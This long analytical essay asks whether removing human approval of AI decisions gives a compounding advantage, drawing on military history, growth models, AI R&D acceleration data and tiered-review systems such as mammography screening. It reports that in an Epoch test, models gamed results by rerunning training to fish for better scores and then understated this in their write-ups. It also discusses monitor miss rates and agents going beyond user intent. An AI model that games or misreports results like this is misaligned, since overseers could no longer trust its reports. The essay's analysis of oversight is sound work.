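At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 500 British tanks, working with aircraft, broke through a 12-kilometre stretch of the German front within hours. Krepinevich notes that British commanders had made no plans to exploit such a fast breakthrough. Britain led in mechanised warfare after the First World War, then lost that lead to Germany.

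Germany used the same methods against the Soviet Union in 1941 and destroyed whole armies. But the Soviet Union had enough territory, people and industry to keep fighting, and in November 1942 its own tank forces surrounded a German army at Stalingrad. Germany's lead was decisive against France, which it defeated in weeks, but not against a coalition that survived long enough to catch up.

The inventor of a military technology can fail to benefit from it, as Britain did with the aircraft carrier. Britain completed the first true carrier, HMS Argus, in 1918. According to Horowitz, the Royal Navy was the world's best at using battleships and saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies instead used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own. Krepinevich also attributes Britain's failure to its need to prepare for three kinds of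 naval war, while the Americans and Japanese could each prepare for one war in the Pacific.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers in December 1941 and conquered much of South-East Asia in the following months. In June 1942, American aircraft sank four of the six at the Battle of Midway. Japan couldn't replace its losses as fast as the United States could, because its economy was less than a fifth the size. By the end of the war, the United States had about a hundred carriers of all sizes.

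### Weapons that only one side had

HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including those of Britain, which had the most to lose. Military Strategy Magazine calls this risk to an innovator's own dominant weapons a "Dreadnought effect". According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the change helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany didn't have a large, outdated fleet to replace.

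Germany's first dreadnought battleship entered service in 1909. When war began in August 1914, Britain had about twenty dreadnoughts and Germany had thirteen. Britain stayed ahead by building more ships, not by having built the first one. At Jutland in 1916, the largest naval battle of the war, the two fleets shot with similar accuracy. About 2.45 percent of British shells hit their targets, compared with 2.3 percent of German ones.

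The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. In those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the Communists won most of the Chinese civil war. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it didn't let the United States get its way everywhere.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949, an American military committee estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 bombs. A monopoly that lasted until then might have been decisive, if American leaders had been willing to use it. The value of a lead therefore depends on how long it lasts and what the leader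 can build in that time.

In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after about five weeks of bombing and 100 hours of ground fighting, and lost only a few hundred soldiers. Krepinevich doesn't count this as a military revolution, because American forces hadn't changed their organisation or methods much. They dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as they had dropped on South-East Asia in 1972. Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi dictator, stayed in power for another twelve years.

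By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States had cut the time between finding a target and attacking it to hours or even minutes, according to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* in Issues in Science and Technology. When intelligence placed Saddam at a restaurant in Baghdad, aircraft struck within minutes, but he survived and stayed free until December. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks but then fought insurgents for years, because their speed was of little use against opponents they couldn't identify.

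### Why do some leads last longer?

According to Horowitz, how a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Nuclear weapons are expensive but don't require armed forces to reorganise much, so a determined rival could follow in four years. Aircraft carriers require both. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and most countries turned to cheaper submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. As a result, the United States has led in carriers since the 1940s but can't use them safely everywhere.

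An actor that keeps human approval could switch to full delegation for little money, since it already has the AI. Horowitz's theory suggests that the main obstacle would be people whose status depends on making the decisions. For example, he notes that fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force, which has been relatively hesitant to invest in drones. Similarly, an army might keep human approval because its officers want to protect their jobs, even where approval does little good.

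Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. They point out that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Much of the knowledge needed to make such parts work together is tacit, meaning people learn it by experience and can't fully write it down. The United States once failed repeatedly to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads because most of the people who had made it had left. Recovering the method took ten years and more than $90 million.

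Andrea and Mauro Gilli mainly compare Germany, which copied the Dreadnought in three to five years, with China, which began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. They judged that twenty years later the Chinese aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22, despite China's large-scale cyber espionage. The military scholar Robert Farley objected that the Dreadnought was easier to copy because it mostly combined existing technologies. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis replied that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its time and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft.

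Even if advanced weapons are hard to copy, a rival doesn't need an equally good weapon to remove an advantage. China has put several hundred stealth fighters into service, and it can also attack the airfields and tanker aircraft that American fighters depend on.

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, affect nearly every part of an economy. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that these technologies change armed forces slowly, through many small improvements, and favour countries with many civilian engineers and companies that use them.

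Russia gained little from being the first country to jam an enemy's radio signals in battle, which it did in 1904 during its war with Japan. It lost the war, and its electrical industry remained weak. When Russia fought Germany at Tannenberg ten years later, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt them properly. Germany captured about 100,000 men. Russia kept up much better in submarines, which needed a smaller group of specialists, so its general poverty can't fully explain why it fell behind in radio communications.

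An actor that drops human approval before it has good monitoring, secure networks and enough skilled engineers might similarly be the first to use a new method but be unable to benefit from it.

Ding and Dafoe estimate that AI might not transform armed forces until around the 2050s if it follows electricity's timeline. That timeline now looks too slow, since the United States and Israel used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale against Iran in 2026, about fifteen years after the advances Ding and Dafoe count from. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) also finds that general-purpose technologies usually bring gradual change, but he thinks AI could be revolutionary.

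The political scientist Stephen Biddle puts more weight on how armies use their forces than on their technology. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, he argues that modern weapons are so deadly that armies can survive only if they disperse, use cover and coordinate their infantry, tanks and artillery. An army that does this well greatly reduces the benefit its enemy gets from better technology.

Biddle attributes the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War to advanced weapons combined with Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions. In July 1944, British forces near Caen in France had far more tanks than the Germans and controlled the air, but they still lost hundreds of tanks attacking a deep, well-prepared defence. If Biddle is right, faster AI decisions would help most against an enemy that leaves itself exposed and much less against one that hides and spreads out.

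His theory fits 1940 and 1991 better than the others because it explains why weapons alone are such a poor predictor of who won. Horowitz's is more useful for predicting how long a lead will last. Neither theory explains the nuclear monopoly well unless we also consider how many bombs the United States had and what its leaders were willing to do with them.

### European conquest

European colonial expansion comes closest to showing that a technological lead can be decisive. In 1790, Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China had a third, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). By 1900, Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land, although a figure that high must include independent countries founded by settlers,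 such as the United States.

Some battles were one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 11,000 men and lost 48. Better tactics might have saved many Sudanese soldiers but probably couldn't have closed a gap of more than 200 to one.

But Europeans conquered many places long before they had machine guns, and they often had other advantages. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already swept through the city. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler in 1532 with 168 men, just after a civil war had divided the empire. In the Americas, disease probably mattered more than weapons in the long run, because it killed so many people that the survivors had little chance of driving the Europeans out.

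Disease killed many Europeans in India, so it doesn't explain the conquest there. The British East India Company relied mostly on Indian soldiers and on divisions among Indian rulers. It won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 largely because an enemy commander had secretly agreed to hold back his troops. Weapons mattered more in Africa after 1880, though quinine also helped Europeans survive malaria, and many of their soldiers were African.

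Ethiopia had both modern weapons and political unity when it defeated the Italians at Adwa in 1896. It had bought rifles and artillery from abroad, and its emperor brought together a large army. Japan bought warships from Britain and learned to improve on them. By 1913 it had two battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts, according to Gilli and Gilli.

The technological lead was decisive mainly where the other side couldn't get similar weapons or unite in time. European states had much the same weapons as each other, so these weapons gave none of them a decisive advantage over the rest. An actor that keeps human approval but has good AI is in a position more like that of France or Germany in 1900 than that of Sudan.

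### How well do these cases fit AI delegation?

The most important difference from past technologies is how quickly a laggard can respond. A navy without a Dreadnought needed years to build one, whereas an actor that requires human approval could drop that rule in an afternoon. Software can also spread faster than ships. Horowitz points out that training an advanced AI takes a lot of computing power, but running a finished one takes much less. An exact copy of a stolen model will also work as well as the original, unlike a fighter built from stolen plans.

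Dropping the approval rule may not be enough, though. The French army already had tanks in 1940, but it would have needed years to retrain its officers and reorganise its units, and the campaign lasted only six weeks. Similarly, an army that has always required approval may not know which decisions its AI handles badly or how to stop the AI when something goes wrong. It could learn much of this before a war, in exercises, while keeping approval in real operations.

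The German army let junior commanders make many decisions without asking their superiors, which helped its tank units advance faster than the French could react in 1940. French doctrine relied on tight central control, and the French commander-in-chief's headquarters had no radio. This is probably the best historical evidence that requiring fewer approvals can help win a campaign, although better communications, surprise and French mistakes also contributed. Like the other cases in this section, it didn't involve machines that acted without approval.

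The same freedom could lead to heavy losses. In August 1870, Prussian commanders began a battle at Spicheren that the head of the general staff hadn't planned. They won, but lost more men than the French. The German officers had years of shared training and could recognise many situations in which their orders no longer made sense. An AI may lack that judgment, or have it only in some situations.

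Lists of military revolutions also tend to overstate the benefit of early adoption. Hundley's RAND study *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* finds that past revolutions gave an advantage to the first country to develop and use them, but historians usually call a change a revolution because it worked. Russia's radio jamming and Britain's attack at Cambrai rarely appear on such lists as revolutions in their own right. A fair estimate of the advantage of moving first would have to include every new method that armies tried and abandoned, and nobody has a complete record of those.

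## Can a small lead compound into dominance?

The value of the American nuclear monopoly depended on how many bombs the United States could build before the Soviet Union had its own. An economic or technological lead can be worth more, because the leader can use its gains to grow even faster. Whether a small lead can become a decisive advantage depends largely on how fast the leader grows and how fast rivals can copy it.

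### Three growth patterns

Suppose one freight broker has dropped human approval and therefore earns 1.2 times as much as a rival that kept it. The lead will grow only if the broker invests the extra money in growing faster. If its owners spend the money on holidays instead, it will still earn 1.2 times as much as the rival in ten years.

Suppose the first broker's business then doubles every 10 months, while its rival's doubles every 12. After five years, the first business has doubled six times and the second five times, so the first is twice as large. It would need almost 17 years to become ten times as large. Both firms are growing exponentially, meaning that each one's growth rate stays constant.

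Growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate rises with size. The simplest formula for this, which Forethought uses for countries, is:

Y = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y is output after t years, Y0 is output at the start, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. If k is 0.1 a year, economies that start at 1.2 and 1.0 initially grow by about 12 and 10 percent a year. By year five their outputs are 3 and 2, and by year eight they are 30 and 5. The leader's output has gone from 1.2 times its rival's to 6 times. Four months later the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it no longer applies by then, because energy, land or raw materials would have run short first.

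Copying can stop a lead from growing. If output doubles every year and rivals copy everything the leader does after six months, the leader's output stays about 1.4 times theirs (2^0.5).

| Year | Lead if output doubles every 10 months instead of 12 | Lead if growth speeds up with size | Lead if rivals copy after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
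| 8 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

If the restrained actor gives in after two years, then under exponential growth both brokers double every 10 months and the lead stays at 1.3. But when growth speeds up with size, the lead keeps growing. Both economies in that example have the same k, and the leader is ahead only because it started out larger. A rival could copy all the leader's methods and still fall further behind, so even a short period of full delegation could have a permanent effect.

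### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson argued that a small lead could compound into dominance. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years, and as long as they grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson thinks this pattern would end once AI and robots could do all the work people do. A country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

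His first objection to his own argument is that countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so their growth rate depends on the bloc's size. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country had the same AI, and the United States traded with no one while the other countries traded among themselves, the others would at first grow three times as fast. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output.

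This is a severe limit for a lone actor. Full delegation relaxes it, but only as much as the edge allows. Suppose dropping approval lets an actor grow m times as fast as a restrained economy of the same size. In Davidson's model, it can then outgrow all its rivals combined only if its share of world output is larger than:

1 / (1 + m)

If m is 1.25, the actor needs 44 percent of world output instead of 50 percent. A country with 25 percent of world output needs an m of 3, and a company with 1 percent needs an m of 99. If the rivals also drop human approval, m falls back to 1 and the required share returns to 50 percent.

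Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. He calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. America and its allies together already produce more than half. But these advantages come from better AI or more partners, neither of which requires dropping human approval.

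No country is self-sufficient, either. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, mainly because no country can make advanced chips by itself. He argues that a leader with over half of world output would still be ahead, and that the loss might not last. An economy that doubles every year would recover in 19 months, and one that doubles every week in 11 days. But the claim that the leader would stay ahead assumes that it and its rivals lose equally, and a country on its own would probably lose more than a bloc whose members can still trade with each other.

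Davidson is most convinced by the objection that rivals can copy the leader. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, the announcement and one graph made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent. The leader's companies also have good reason to sell abroad, because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. Davidson describes American AI teaching German workers to build robots in existing German factories, so that the next generation of robots would start out in Germany too.

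He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a single company is less likely to manage it, though he calls the idea "strikingly plausible".

### How fast can rivals copy?

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast AI 2027, replied that copying might be too slow to matter. If a country's AI made progress at 100 times the normal human pace, foreign engineers who took apart its latest product would still need months to understand it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because no human would know the important secrets. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in AI research could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

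The disagreement is about the diffusion lag. If output doubles every D months and rivals copy after a lag of L months, the lead is:

2^(L/D)

With a doubling time of twelve months and a lag of six months, this gives the 1.4 in the table. If output starts doubling every month while the lag stays at six months, the lead grows to a factor of 64. But if AI also cuts the lag to two weeks, the lead is 1.4 again.

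Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier has a finished product to learn from. Kokotajlo agreed that countries with similarly capable AI might copy almost 100 times faster too, but he had been thinking of rivals whose AI was months behind. He also dropped one of his examples, in which a small country with 5 percent of the world's computing power is six months ahead of the United States, because America's much larger supply of chips would let it catch up quickly.

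A restrained actor has AI of similar quality by definition, so Kokotajlo's argument doesn't apply to it at the start. The argument could apply later if full delegation gave the leader better AI. Human approval can also lengthen the rival's lag. Suppose a rival's AI takes two weeks to copy a product, and its managers take two more to approve production. If output doubles every month, the approval delay raises the leader's output from 1.4 times the rival's to twice the rival's. If output doubles every year, the delay raises that ratio by only about 3 percent.

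### AI that improves AI

AI research is the most likely route from a small lead to a large one, because the models it produces can do more of the research. An AI company can put a new model to work on the next one as soon as training ends, whereas a freight broker has to turn extra profit into staff and customers before it can grow. Pistillo and colleagues report that some AI companies expect an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

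The best evidence that this has begun is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR measured progress with an index that combines benchmark scores. It found that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

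METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It is less sure why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Mowshowitz adds that the result surprised some well-informed people, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

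But Anthropic achieved all this while people still set the overall direction and approved the most consequential steps, so whatever part of the doubling came from AI went to an actor that kept human approval. AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Pistillo and colleagues. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

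### Can AI invent better training methods?

For a lead to compound without people, AI must find improvements by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

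On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved only 15 percent, and that gain seems to have come from older methods the model had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). In their write-ups, Fable 5 barely mentioned this and Sol didn't mention it at all.

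The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the published method, but still fell short of it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with ideas.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reached a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

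These tests cover three research problems, and models have improved since. Epoch also didn't compare the models with human researchers, and a good team with the same budget might well have failed too, since a published method is usually one success among many failed attempts. The inflated write-ups seem to matter more for full delegation, because a company with nobody checking could adopt a method that slows training and gains nothing. If it then built its next model with that method, errors could compound in the same way as improvements.

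### Computing power and harder ideas

Even very fast researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's staff if it has really doubled the pace of progress.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and partly because researchers find methods that get more out of it. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. To double the total, methods must then improve three times as fast. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding new methods:

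progress in methods = (labour)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

With computing power held constant, tripling the rate of progress in methods takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

Ideas also get harder to find. A faster company uses up the easy ones sooner, so it needs ever more labour to keep the same pace. Cotra's final estimate, which she calls very uncertain, is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. She notes that staff informally report about 12 times.

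That is far more than the estimates from earlier in the year, when Anthropic's staff put the gain at four and Thomas Kwa put it at about 2.5. Researchers may have sped up a great deal since the spring, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that growth in computing power for experiments also contributed. This is separate from the computing power for training, which METR ruled out. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. After accounting for this growth, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself.

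Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Tadepalli uses, shows why the share can fall so much. Doubling both labour and computing power for experiments makes research twice as fast, while doubling only labour makes it 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Labour alone therefore provides about 46 percent of the speed gained by doubling both.

A rival that keeps human approval can therefore offset its disadvantage by buying more computing power. It would need 31 percent more for experiments to match the 13 percent gain in research that dropping approval might bring.

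Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement raises AI researchers' productivity by a larger percentage than the work needed to find the next one grows. If each improvement makes them 10 percent more productive and the next takes 5 percent more work, each takes 4.5 percent less time than the one before. If the next takes 15 percent more work, progress slows down. Fixed computing power makes acceleration much harder to sustain. Under Greenblatt's rule, 10 percent more labour speeds up research by only 5.4 percent, so if each improvement still takes 5 percent more work than the last, it takes only 0.4 percent less time.

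Other limits may appear only once AI has removed the current ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says hard-to-automate tasks could take up a growing share of researchers' time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also points to the need to collect data from real-world experiments, and warns that some bottlenecks may go unrecognised because they aren't yet blocking progress.

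If progress slows for any of these reasons, a lead of the same length gives less of an advantage. A six-month lead matters a lot when models double in ability every two months, but little when they improve by 10 percent a year.

### How much of the compounding comes from dropping approval?

At today's pace, a small lead would probably not compound much. The 13 percent gain in research applies only to methods. If methods contribute half of all progress, AI capabilities would improve about 6.5 percent faster, or a little over three extra weeks of progress a year. After five years, the leader would be about four months ahead. Rivals that copy the leader within six months could keep up. Dropping human approval of larger decisions could add to the lead, but this estimate leaves that out.

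Other causes have had much larger effects. Epoch AI found that progress since 2023 sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, a new type of model whose abilities have improved two to three times as fast as those of other models.

The revenue that pays for computing power can also compound at a company that doesn't hand all its decisions to AI. People make the major decisions at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's almost triples every year.

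Approval could matter far more if AI development becomes very fast. Suppose each new model is twice as capable as the last, takes 120 days to develop, and needs six days of human approval before the company trains and releases it. In a 360-day year, a company that delegates everything to AI completes 3 generations, while one that keeps human approval completes 2.86. The first company's models are then about 1.1 times as capable as the second's. Now suppose development takes only 12 days but approval still takes six. The first company completes 30 generations and the second 20, and this ten-generation lead makes the first company's models about a thousand times as capable.

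Nobody knows whether development can get that fast. Today's largest training runs take weeks or months, and a company can't shorten them much without more chips. Diminishing returns would also make it hard to double ability thirty times in a year. But present measurements can't settle the question, because the same six days can be trivial or overwhelming depending on the pace of development, and METR's findings suggest that the pace is rising.

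### What would a decisive advantage require?

For a small lead to compound into dominance, dropping human approval must make the actor grow faster. A one-time increase in output isn't enough. The gain must also exceed the losses from errors, exploitation and reduced legitimacy. In AI research, the actor also needs models that can find real improvements and report them honestly, because no people check their work.

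Growth must then keep accelerating long enough to turn a small lead into dominance, even though computing power is limited and ideas get harder to find. With ordinary exponential growth, a lead like the first broker's takes well over a decade to become overwhelming.

The leader must also get far enough ahead before rivals see the need to drop their own approval rules. Secrecy would help, and AI companies already use unreleased models internally. The diffusion lag, the time rivals take to catch up with the leader's advances, must stay long compared with the time the leader takes to double its output. That is unlikely while rivals have similar AI.

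The leader also needs enough resources of its own. If it is one of five AI companies with equal computing power and the other four pool theirs, it has a fifth of the total. By the rule for countries, it would have to grow four times as fast as a restrained company of its size. If the others don't cooperate, it only has to outgrow each of them separately, but they might still unite later. The leader would also have to withstand any sabotage, force or trade embargo they used while they still could.

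Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions probably understates the chance of a decisive advantage, because the conditions aren't independent. Six independent conditions with a 60 percent chance each would all hold about 5 percent of the time, but very fast progress in AI would make several of these conditions more likely at once. It would widen the gap that a few days of approval can open, leave rivals less time to notice, and make what they copy obsolete sooner. Most of the chance of a decisive advantage lies in scenarios where AI can already do nearly all of its own research.

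## How much of the gain survives if people decide only at key points?

An actor that keeps human approval can use tiered review, which sends people only the actions that are costly, irreversible or unusual. If it picks those actions well, it could work almost as fast as an actor that delegates everything and still prevent most of the serious mistakes.

Suppose the second freight broker replaces its €10,000 rule with tiered review. For each action, its software estimates how much the broker could lose, whether it could undo the action, and how closely the action resembles earlier ones that went well. A €12,000 contract with a familiar haulier, which the broker can cancel until the lorry leaves, goes out at once. A €3,000 payment to a new bank account waits for the manager's approval, because the money would be hard to recover. Each week the manager also checks a random sample of what the software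 approved.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest considering how easily someone can verify the result. Software can check a mathematical proof, but open-ended research needs either expensive oversight or an agent the owner has good reason to trust. They propose that in unpredictable conditions, people should step in when a problem arises instead of at fixed checkpoints.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of tiered review. The agent can read and search files without a check, because this changes nothing. It can edit files within the user's project, also without a check, because the user can restore earlier versions. A classifier screens everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

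### A thousand actions

Suppose a job consists of 1,000 actions. The AI needs one minute for each, and a person needs ten minutes to review one. If a person reviews every action, the job takes 11,000 minutes. If a person reviews 2 percent of them, it takes 1,200 minutes, and with no review it takes 1,000. Full delegation is therefore 11 times as fast as full review, but only 1.2 times as fast as reviewing 2 percent of the actions.

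The edge grows as the AI gets faster, because the reviews still take 200 minutes.

| AI time per action | Review all | Review 2% | Review none | Edge over tiered review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11,000 min | 1,200 min | 1,000 min | 1.2 |
| 6 seconds | 10,100 min | 300 min | 100 min | 3 |
| 0.6 seconds | 10,010 min | 210 min | 10 min | 21 |

The restrained actor would have to cut its reviews from 20 to two to keep the edge at 1.2 when the AI is ten times faster. If the AI were a hundred times faster, the actor could spend only two minutes on review for the whole job.

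These figures assume that the AI stops work during every review. If the other 980 actions don't depend on the 20 under review, the AI can carry on with them. At the original speed, the 200 minutes of review fit within the 1,000 minutes of work, and the edge from handing over every decision almost disappears. With an AI ten times faster, one reviewer would take twice as long as the AI, but two could keep up. An actor can recover much of the lost speed by hiring more reviewers if the actions are independent, but extra reviewers help much less when each decision determines what happens next.

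Checking a sample of actions afterwards causes no delay, but it usually finds only common problems. If a flaw affects 5 percent of the actions the software approves, a random sample of ten has a 40 percent chance of including a bad one, and a sample of fifty has a 92 percent chance. Both samples would usually miss a disastrous action that occurs once in 1,000, so the software has to send such actions to a person for approval beforehand.

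The overall catch rate of these advance reviews is the share of harmful actions that the software sends to people, multiplied by the share of those that people stop. If the software sends eight of ten harmful actions to the manager and she stops six of them, the catch rate is 60 percent. Even if she stopped all eight, it would be only 80 percent.

### Sorting mammograms

The best large test of sorting cases by risk is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast cancer screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also gave the radiologists decision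 support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening. The AI group also had 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that earlier results showed 44.2 percent less reading work and no significant increase in false positives.

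Standard screening takes two readings per woman, so a 44.2 percent cut leaves about 1.12 readings per woman. Roughly 12 percent of mammograms in the AI group therefore got a second reading. The design could not save more than half the readings, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

The trial shows that radiologists can do much less reading and still find at least as many cancers. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sorting, because the decision support may also have helped. It also doesn't measure the advantage of full delegation, since the comparison group had no AI and neither group left the decision to AI alone.

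*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives some idea of what would happen if nobody looked at the low-risk mammograms. It analysed 1,254 cancers, of which radiologists had found 949 at screening. The software gave its top score to 92.7 percent of those 949, so automatically clearing mammograms with lower scores would have missed 69 of them. It gave the top score to only 40 percent of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, though some of these may not have been visible at screening.

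Better software may not close that gap. The study that compared software versions found that a newer one gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists caught at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but to no more of the interval cancers.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, came closer to testing AI by itself. AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist found 4% more. The radiologist may have added a few detections, but the margins of error overlap. Radiologists still discussed the mammograms that the AI flagged before deciding whether to call a woman back.

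Sorting should work less well against an opponent than in cancer screening, because an opponent can adapt to it. A dishonest haulier can learn which payments go through automatically and make his look like them. Screening programmes can also check how well the software sorts, because they learn about many of the cancers they missed when women later fall ill, whereas a broker may never learn that it overpaid.

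Mammograms also arrive at a steady rate and can wait a few days, whereas a cyberattack could produce many urgent cases at once. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them after further automatic filtering. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, clearing them at that pace would take almost two years. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

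### Who decides what today?

Many people who program with AI already keep the larger decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made them. On average, users made about 70 percent of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. They made only 20 percent of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

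Claude took more actions per instruction when users gave up more control. It took about eight when the user made more than 80 percent of execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of planning decisions. The number of actions doesn't measure useful output, though, and users may hand over planning mainly on easier tasks.

Some evidence suggests that human direction is valuable. On similar tasks, sessions with at least moderately expert users reached verified success 28 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for novices. If users' decisions made no difference, their expertise should matter much less.

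The 70 percent figure probably overstates how much of the planning people do across all AI coding, because the study left out sessions that ran without a person. Transcripts also may not show who shaped a decision. A user who picks the plan Claude recommended has made the decision, but perhaps using little of her own judgment.

### Recognising a key decision

Tiered review works only if the important decisions reach a person. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The classifier made far fewer errors on harmless work, blocking only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

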